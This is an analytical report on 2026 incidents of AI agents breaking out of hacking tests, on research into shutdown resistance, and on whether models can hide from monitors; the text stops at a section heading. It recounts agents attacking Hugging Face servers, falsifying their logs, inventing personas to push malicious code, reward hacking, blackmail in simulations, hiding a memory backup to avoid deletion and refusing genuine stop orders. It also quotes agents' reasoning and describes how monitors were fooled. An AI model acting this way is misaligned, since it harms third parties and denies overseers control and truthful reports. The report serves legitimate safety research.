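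The agents seem to have been trying more to fool the grader than to steal answers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automatic grader would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for clues about that grader. An AI classifier found this aim in 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. OpenAI did not check transcripts this way, so the agents could have submitted the string and passed without the break-in.

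The agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the transcripts they checked for this, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had mistaken the attack for part of its task. Ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did, but one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset because it regarded this as social engineering. No agent alerted a human, and only three to six considered it.

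According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

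OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents getting internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic caused the service to fail. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new message board. The leaders responsible for incident response had not known about the earlier message board, or had not seen why it mattered.

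Hugging Face noticed the attack first and cut the agents off on 13 July. In a notice published three days later, quoted in the AI Incident Database, it said that an autonomous AI agent had driven the intrusion "end to end". OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer worried about its own data. It linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, following a separate internal alert. Much of the attack had ended before Hugging Face acted, because a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine.

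OpenAI attributes the behaviour largely to training. Its records showed that agents had sometimes been rewarded for cheating and for probing parts of their environment they were not supposed to access. In one exercise, an agent that was meant to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to copy the original and got full credit. Both kinds of behaviour became more common in training runs that contributed to the research model. That makes the behaviour misalignment in Google DeepMind's sense. OpenAI also found that the standard instructions and software it gives customers can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same.

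Both investigations have gaps. OpenAI chose which dates the outside investigators could examine, and those dates excluded the deeper break-in to its own systems on 19 July. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They concede that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

The two accounts also differ on whether agents tampered with the records. OpenAI reports that no tampering attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, all of them small, obvious tests. The accounts may describe different records. Either way, METR's June finding that no agent had effectively interfered with the evidence now looks less secure, although the agents' reasoning suggests they were trying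 to fool the grader and barely considered human readers.

### Anthropic's four incidents

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought its model Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, it came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in them, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

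All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic describes what its models did:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
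- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. Anthropic had changed its mind by September, after its researchers edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and reran the model from various points in the transcript. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. The researchers also showed separate copies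 of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the task history, and those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and also describes the model as reckless.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a legitimate target, and almost never questioned this. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The internal model stopped, but this is less reassuring than it looks because it continued in most reruns.

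Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. METR has agreed to investigate independently, which matters because Anthropic is judging its own product. The search of 481 million transcripts is reassuring about incidents where an agent gets onto the internet and attacks somebody, but it is much less informative about an agent that misbehaves inside the company's own network, since the first pass could not be expected to flag it.

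### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the last week of July during a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions outside the authority they had been given, spread across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded its authority in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs.

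Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's long effort to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic had not found concealment in its own four incidents, but this agent was hiding from its targets, and there is no sign that it was hiding from the institute. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

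The maintainer refused the code. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. The activity began on 25 July. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the exercise while it was running, and the institute learned of the activity only on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour.

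The design of the exercise made things worse. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, had the developers' safety filters turned off, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going out of bounds. But agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly, so impossible tasks can't fully explain this behaviour, although they explain much of the Hugging Face attack.

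*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation to find out how the model had understood it. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models produced similar but less pronounced results.

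### Cheating spreads between agents

Cheating spread quickly among OpenAI's agents. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents were using the main board within a few hours of its first message, and that most of the ideas and information agents then shared there were ways to cheat. On 9 July, one agent announced that it could falsify part of the record of its own actions, and it posted the code. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had tampered with their records, and nearly a hundred eventually copied the techniques. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to test cheats for the others. In UK AISI's test, agents built on one another's work on a smaller scale by reusing abandoned accounts.

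Although reward hacking is much less serious than breaking into a company, the Hugging Face attack grew out of it and spread in much the same way. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were on the message board before the attack took off, and more than 90% of them joined in. These agents may have been unusually ready to cooperate, because OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool and believes that the habit carried over to improvised channels. Even so, a team that runs many agents together should not treat their failures as independent, because one undetected cheat can lead to dozens more.

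### Were the agents "rogue"?

News coverage often called the agents rogue. The AI Incident Database, for example, lists a New York Times headline about "OpenAI's Rogue A.I. Agents". Many security practitioners dislike the word because it takes attention away from the people who ran the tests. Willison wrote of the British incident that it was the institute that had "accidentally attacked other companies".

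Weak security contributed to these incidents. Two of the three organisations had left internet access open, one by mistake and one on purpose. OpenAI's staff saw an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the tests continue. The agents got into Hugging Face partly with passwords and keys that its users had left exposed on the public internet. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

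But weak security only explains how the agents got out, and not why they did. Security teams should fix the weaknesses and also investigate the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's agents found and exploited flaws that nobody had known about, and they wrote down that they had no permission.

The evidence that a model knowingly exceeded its authority is strong for OpenAI's agents. It is fairly strong for Mythos 5, which kept attacking as signs mounted that the situation was real, although it wrote in its reasoning that nothing was real. It is weak for Opus 4.7, where "reckless" seems about right. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats misalignment as a contributing cause alongside poor containment, and insists that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves. That seems the most sensible position, because a model will try the next gap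 if a team only repairs the environment, and retraining alone would mean relying on training that has already failed once.

The agents were trying to pass a test, and none of the investigators found that they had turned against their developers for purposes of their own. "Rogue" suggests that they had, so it is still a poor word for what happened. Scientific American's description of the AISI case as part of "a growing problem of control" is closer to the facts.

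Although the agents had a narrow purpose, 66 of the 100 that joined the Hugging Face attack at its busiest time showed a broader interest in getting hold of shared infrastructure or credentials, roughly as Omohundro predicted for the chess robot. The access they gained could also outlast them. On 19 July a different internal model at OpenAI found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make itself an administrator again. So METR's finding that agents don't make serious bids for long-term power may still be true of their motives, but they can leave lasting access for the next agent without planning to.

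### How far the harm was bounded

| | Harm | Time to discovery | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Code run on 41 servers; four private repositories copied; 956 of OpenAI's secrets exposed | Hugging Face: days. OpenAI: nine days after the break-in, 23 days after the June alert | Credentials and servers replaceable; copied data not recoverable |
| Anthropic | A malicious package on 15 systems; user data copied and records deleted | Up to about seven months | Deleted records recoverable only from backups; copied data not recoverable |
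| UK AISI | None found | About three days | Accounts and code mostly removable |

The harm was real but limited. Nobody has reported injuries or lasting disruption, and companies know how to repair most of the damage to systems. OpenAI's responders, for example, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and rebuilt the affected systems. Copied data is the main exception, because no one can take it back. But OpenAI's agents were looking for clues about a grader and had no evident use for the rest of what they took. A criminal with the same access could have done far more with it.

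The record gives less support to the first premise of the argument for weighting future models more heavily, that people find and correct most present misbehaviour. OpenAI found signs of misbehaviour in May and June and did not correct it. Anthropic took about seven months to find the incident from January. When something did stop an agent, it was often luck or an outsider: Hugging Face's security staff, a suspicious volunteer who maintained some software, or the unexplained shutdown of the agents leading the attack. The harm stayed limited, but mostly for reasons other than the developers' oversight.

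These cases are also difficult to turn into a catch rate. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents now known, but 75% is accurate only if the second search missed nothing, and it includes incidents that Anthropic found long after the damage. In the formula for expected loss, only attempts caught in time count as catches. The institute's case qualifies, but the Hugging Face attack and at least two of Anthropic's incidents do not.

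The known cases also don't represent the unknown ones. When an agent attacks another company, the victim may complain, but there is no such victim when an agent falsifies a report or quietly copies a file within its own company. METR observed that routine monitoring would catch such things, but that doesn't help a company that doesn't monitor. All three sets of incidents took place in hacking tests with safeguards turned off, so agents doing ordinary work probably attempt far fewer break-ins, though this gives no reason to think that people would catch a larger share of them.

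A more defensible version of the premise is that people usually discover serious misbehaviour once it reaches somebody outside, but often too late to prevent the damage. If so, present models deserve more weight than the illustrative calculation gave them. If a team catches half of present models' attempts in time instead of 95%, and nothing else in the example changes, the probability at which future models become the larger concern rises from about 3% to about 20%.

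## Whether AI models resist being shut down

In the 2026 incidents, people could stop the agents without their consent. UK AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of noticing unusual traffic. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that this works because a model's resistance takes effect only if the program running the model carries out its output. It still matters whether models would resist if they could, because people often stop an agent just by telling it to stop, which works only if the model complies, and an agent with broad permissions could act before anyone shuts it down.

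### Four reasons an agent might carry on

Suppose the operator of the sales-report agent tells it to stop when the report is nearly done, and it keeps working. That is shutdown resistance whatever the cause, and there are at least four possible causes:

- Finishing the task: the agent puts the report ahead of the order.
- Valuing its own continued operation: the agent would resist even if it had no work left.
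- Distrusting the order: the agent believes an attacker sent it.
- Misreading its instructions: the agent takes the order as a deadline, or thinks the operator wants the report first.

If an AI agent resists shutdown because it misread the order, that is closer to a mistake than to misalignment, and clearer wording should fix it. If it resists because it distrusts the order, the distrust may be justified. If the order was clear and genuine, resisting to finish a task and resisting to keep running are both misalignment. The second is more worrying because it gives the agent a reason to resist in every job, while an agent that only wants to finish its report has no reason to resist once the report is done.

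### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and three colleagues described the kind of agent they wanted instead. Their requirements, which the philosopher David Thorstad lists in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), go beyond obeying stop orders. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

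In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks the narrower question of whether anyone can design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition makes the problem hard, since an agent that never does anything meets the other two.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of whatever it wants if it keeps running and none if it stops, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press its shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect 5 units. If it can give up 1 unit to cut the chance to 10%, it can expect 9 minus 1, or 8, so it interferes. The designers could reward it for stopping, but if they make stopping worth 12 units, it will press the button itself. Only a reward of exactly 10 makes it indifferent to whether the button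 is pressed, and that figure changes whenever the agent's prospects change.

Thornley proves a general version of this. The proof assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares only about the consequences of its actions, not about whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. Like Omohundro's chess robot, such an agent can resist shutdown without fearing death. It will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects from continuing to run, and to get the button pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects from shutting down.

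Some philosophers would accept an AI agent that wants to be shut down. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, calls this a promising approach to safety. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein considers this problem less serious.

### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad thinks these arguments need much stronger assumptions to show that it would be hard to shut down an agent whose actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Staying on helps an agent achieve many goals when each is considered alone, but an agent may have several goals at once, including respecting what people want. A catastrophe would also make most goals harder to achieve.

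Thorstad's best point is that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, and the request itself can change that preference. He compares this with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly, and an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying and defying them.

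Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who conclude that agents are likely to avoid shutdown in some situations they never encountered in training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. Thorstad replies that models learn general features of situations, so a model trained not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. He also warns that some proposed remedies have serious drawbacks. One method trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so they may pass up useful work that takes longer.

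These are good reasons not to treat the theorems as predictions about language models. They are less reassuring for a security team, because an agent that ignores a stop order during an ordinary outage is a problem even when there is no risk of catastrophe. Also, a stop order counts as evidence of danger only if the agent believes it came from someone entitled to give it.

### The experiments of 2025

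Two experiments from 2025 did much to make shutdown resistance a public worry. Both tested models that their developers have since replaced.

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if shutdown interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when it was told to put shutdown above everything else.

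A team at Google DeepMind traced much of the resistance to ambiguous instructions. The models had been told to solve the problems and to accept shutdown, but not which took priority. When the team gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply, resistance disappeared in all three models it tested. It stayed at zero even when the team told the models that a newer system would replace them. The models also complied every time the shutdown order came after they had finished the maths. These results are strong evidence against a general wish to keep running, at least in those three models, but the team did not test Grok 4.

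The ambiguity explanation is only partly reassuring. A model that was unsure which instruction took priority often chose the task and interfered with its own shutdown to finish it. This is a small-scale example of Omohundro's argument, with the goal supplied by the user. The user can also supply a rule that overrides this goal, but such a rule may not work on a goal that the model acquired in training.

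The other experiment, Anthropic's agentic misalignment study, put 16 models in fictional crises. In the best-known one, a model reads emails revealing that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut it down at five o'clock. Claude Opus 4 was among the models that resorted to blackmail. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the events were real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that someone was testing it.

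The study cannot show that the models were motivated by self-preservation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, points out that the scenarios made harmful action the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so the model may just have been solving the problem it was given. Some models also reasoned about their value to the organisation rather than about themselves. Because every scenario was an acute crisis, the study did not test quieter forms of self-preservation, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources in advance.

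Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the original study, that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the original scenario. But when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising that it was being tested, its blackmail rate rose to about 7%. So at least some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

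Lynch and colleagues also describe a newer case, a simulation in which an operator told an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to wind up its work. The agent's instructions were to comply gracefully with any shutdown. It reasoned, "First, I need to back myself up. I can't risk being deleted." It published a copy of its memory files, and when the operator objected, it removed the visible copy and kept a hidden one. No unfinished task or unclear instruction obviously explains this. But the researchers were searching for bad behaviour and chose the most striking transcripts, so the case shows that a model can behave this way, not how often it does.

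### The SysAdmin study

The hardest results to interpret come from *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, July 2026), in which seven models administered a Linux computer in a closed test environment. Each run consisted of ten tasks, such as configuring a server. In some runs, the model received a security alert with an instruction to abandon its work. The alert included a code from the model's opening instructions.

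GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. It called the alert an "unverified request", although the code was correct, and in one case it asked for a digitally signed message, which the test could not provide. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of alerts as attempts to trick it (social engineering). It reasoned that an attacker could have taken the code from its opening instructions, and that a genuine alert would have come in a system message, which carries the operator's standing instructions, rather than in a user message. Grok 4 also treated alerts as attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a faster version of Grok 4 showed no such resistance.

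The same models showed little sign of seeking power. Azarm and colleagues looked for behaviour such as hoarding resources, hiding actions and granting themselves unneeded access. After correcting for the AI grader's errors, they found such behaviour in 0% to 5.6% of tasks, depending on the model. They scored refusals of the alert separately, as resistance to a change of goal.

One variation bears on whether the models valued their own operation. In half the runs, the instructions warned that the model would face termination if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Grok 4 refused alerts twice as often under this threat. When its score was just below the threshold, Opus 4.6 often went back to fix earlier failures and wrote that it was doing so to get above 70%. That could be self-preservation, or it could be an ordinary response to a target, since an agent pursuing a good score would do the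 same.

### Misalignment or good security?

There is a security case for refusing. Attackers could easily disable an agent that obeys anyone who claims there is an emergency, perhaps just before a break-in that it would have noticed. Developers train models to ignore instructions hidden in documents, and a sudden order to drop everything looks a lot like one. A fixed code is also weak proof of identity, because anybody who has seen it can reuse it. Opus 4.6 had no evidence that anyone had stolen the code, but a security engineer might share the concern.

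The case against refusing is that the operator had followed the agreed procedure. Azarm and colleagues could not send Claude system messages mid-conversation, so they could not meet its demand. An agent that makes up its own standard of proof can become impossible to stop by message, however good its reasons sound. Stopping by mistake also usually does less harm than continuing by mistake. When a system administrator's agent wrongly stops, somebody loses an hour's work, but the damage could be much worse if it wrongly carries on during a break-in. An agent that doubts a stop order should therefore normally pause and ask for confirmation, though pausing may be dangerous if the agent is running a power grid.

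SysAdmin doesn't show which description fits, because Azarm and colleagues report no forged alerts. A model that rejected 65% of genuine alerts and all forged ones would be too cautious but would be telling them apart, while one that rejected 65% of both would not be checking anything useful. A better test would include genuine and forged orders, give the model a reliable way to tell them apart, and record what it does after checking. If the model refuses an order it has confirmed as genuine, distrust is no longer a good explanation.

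### Testing with signed orders

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tested how seven models respond to an order to stop. The researchers inserted the order at various points in recordings of agents at work. The order carried a digital signature, and the model could request a check of the signature before deciding. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of orders in one set of programming tasks, 3.6% in a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' sessions.

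Biyani and colleagues had earlier run similar trials without signatures. In some of these, they planted forged orders in files that the agent read, so that stopping was the wrong response. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Operator's orders not obeyed, signature check available | Operator's orders not obeyed, no check | Forged orders obeyed, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
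| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 shows the clearest example of behavior that looks like resistance to shutdown but probably isn't. It ignored nearly a quarter of the operator's unsigned orders and almost all the forged ones, but it obeyed every order in this set when orders were signed. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked very obedient, but it also stopped for most of the forgeries. Gemini would score higher than Fable 5 on a shutdown test that used only genuine orders.

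The signature check did not remove all the resistance. In the developers' sessions, Qwen failed to comply with 5.4% of the orders it had confirmed as genuine. Kimi K3 confirmed one order, then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. Other failures were misreadings. After receiving an order to stop because the agent had used 95% of its computing budget, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." In the developers' sessions, 18.5% of the failures that Biyani and colleagues classified came from models that agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

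Biyani and colleagues also sorted the reasons that models gave. On Terminal-Bench 2, models called the order suspicious in 39% of failures, put the task first in 22%, and gave no reason in 24%. The study had no separate category for wanting to keep running, so any such cases would be among the 9% labelled "other" or the 24% with no stated reason.

The test doesn't show whether models would reject an invalid signature, because every signature that a model checked was valid. GPT-5.6 Sol asked for a check in only 7% of the Terminal-Bench trials but nearly always stopped anyway, which suggests that an attacker might only need to claim that an order was signed. The test also begins when the order arrives, so an agent that had talked its operator out of sending one would score as fully compliant, even though it would fail Soares and colleagues' requirement not to manipulate people.

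### When the agent's own fate is at stake

Testing whether models value their own operation requires varying what the agent stands to lose. Zhang and colleagues did this in November 2026 with 15 models and 142 scenarios. In each scenario, a simulated person leaves the agent to decide something about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own fault. The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the self-preservation episodes, the step the person needed never happened.

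These rates are much higher than those in the signed-order test, but they measure something different. The agents had discretion and were not defying a direct order, and each scenario combined seven or eight pressures towards self-preservation. The count also includes agents that protested and then complied, and agents that handed the decision back to the person, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did in 43% of its cases. Handing the decision back may be quite reasonable.

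The differences between scenarios are more informative than the overall rate. The agent blocked the needed step in 24% of episodes when it faced permanent deletion and in 12% when it faced restriction instead. It mentioned its own fate in 10% of episodes under deletion and 3% under restriction, but mentioned the task in 12% under both. In another comparison, agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a short knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it had no such consequence.

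Other comparisons suggest that self-interest isn't the main reason agents resist. Agents resisted a cost cut in 51% of episodes when it would remove them, and in 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool. A coding agent that had to delete itself and its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held a clinic's only copy of some notes. In the second case, the agent was protecting something its users needed, and a person might well have hesitated too.

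### How far the evidence supports a motive

There is strong evidence, from several research groups, that models sometimes resist shutdown in order to finish a task. This resistance fell, as expected, when researchers removed the conflict or told the model which instruction took priority. Distrust and misreading are also well-supported causes, and those two together probably explain much of the behavior that looked most alarming in 2025 and in the SysAdmin study.

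Some evidence suggests that models act to protect their own operation. The strongest is the deliberate wrong answers, because the questions stayed the same and only the consequence for the agent changed. But the models may have been playing a part they learned from stories about AIs facing deletion. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues make no claim about intent, though they note that an agent playing a part can still do harm once it has tools. No one has yet shown that a model has a wish to survive that persists from one job to the next and regularly overrides clear, verified orders. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 disobeyed at most 0.3% of signed orders in any of the three sets of tasks.

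The motive may still be present despite those low rates. Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers suppressed its awareness of the test, and agents in the signed-order trials had no chance to prevent an order in advance. The trials also covered only goals users supplied, so they provide little evidence about goals a model might have picked up in training.

Security teams can act on the evidence without knowing why agents resist being shut down. Any agent with a task already has a reason to keep working after it is told to stop, and this reason may grow stronger as companies give agents longer tasks. Teams should check that an agent has actually stopped, because in 35% of the self-preservation cases that Zhang and colleagues recorded, the agent promised to take the step the person needed but never did.

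## Whether present models can hide from their overseers

Checking that an agent has stopped works only if the agent can't hide what is still running. Most of what people know about how models behave also depends on models being unable to hide their behavior, because it comes from logs, reasoning traces and test results. A model that could evade all of these would look just like a harmless one.

Covert capability is a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight used to evaluate and restrain it. This ability separates the present case from the future one. A model can have the ability without being inclined to use it. A model can also be inclined to deceive its overseers but lack the ability, as with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were trying to fool a grader but left investigators plenty of evidence.

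Hiding well takes a combination of skills. Suppose the sales-report agent tried to secretly copy the customer table. It would have to know which of its actions the company logs, and plan the copy without writing the plan where somebody might read it. It would then have to complete many steps without a mistake and give an account of the night's work that matched the records.

### METR's test of four developers

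The broadest outside check so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For the report, METR had access to the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw reasoning. METR assessed the companies rather than any single product, so its findings also cover models that the companies use internally but haven't released.

METR asked whether agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, and how well it would withstand attempts to find it and shut it down. It sorted the evidence under three headings:

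- Means, or what harmful things the agents were able to do. They could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. They could, for example, recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing its source code. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.
- Motive, or whether they might try. The main evidence was METR's catalogue of agents cheating and overreaching on hard tasks. METR also considered what the companies' training rewarded, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour.
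- Opportunity, or whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards. Real monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and it was possible to disable or fool them.

The agents were therefore weakest at the skills that hiding requires. METR also concluded that none of the four companies' best models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down, so a model planning an elaborate deception would have had to put the plan into text that a monitor could read. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. This makes the written reasoning better evidence, because a model trained to write reasoning that pleases its readers might leave out whatever would displease them.

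A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and managed to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR inferred that current models, whose "notes" can be monitored, would find it very hard to do the same. That seems right for models that need to write things down. But the existing monitors were not much of an obstacle in themselves, so the protection would largely disappear if a model could plan without writing.

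METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This is reassuring about the worst cases, but it assumes that somebody is suspicious enough to investigate. If nobody is, even a deployment that isn't robust could keep running. In June, OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the tests continue.

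METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially "in the coming months" and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. A company that read the report in May would have been wrong to treat it as a lasting clearance.

The assessment also leaves out indirect ways of undermining human control. An agent that deliberately does poor safety research or slants its advice to managers can do so on authorised computers with its usual permissions, so a search for unauthorised agents would not find it. For an AI developer this may be more worrying, because the damage would carry over into the next model.

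METR acknowledges that the companies' cooperation shaped the pilot. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Participants could redact or anonymise private details, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the central question. Still, the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

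### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers some of what METR left out. Its section on misalignment concerns two models that existed on 15 July: Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. It considers the danger that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later.

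Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model could hold back effort across safety research generally or sabotage particular projects. It could plant weaknesses in code or poison training data to help future misaligned models. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep a rogue deployment running within Anthropic. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Only the copying and the rogue deployment resemble what METR looked for in the spring.

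In this argument, known misalignment is what Anthropic has already seen, such as a model going too far to finish a task. Unknown misalignment is whatever Anthropic has missed, and it can be pervasive or context-dependent. A pervasively misaligned model misbehaves across a wide range of situations, while a context-dependent one does so only in particular circumstances. For example, it might do honest work for months and sabotage only the training data for its own successor. Ordinary testing is much more likely to reveal pervasive misalignment, because almost any test could trigger it.

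| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the danger | Would Anthropic prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Present, but expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Two further claims address the gaps. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways sufficiently cover the threat, and Claim 8 is that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

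### Why so much depends on Claim 1

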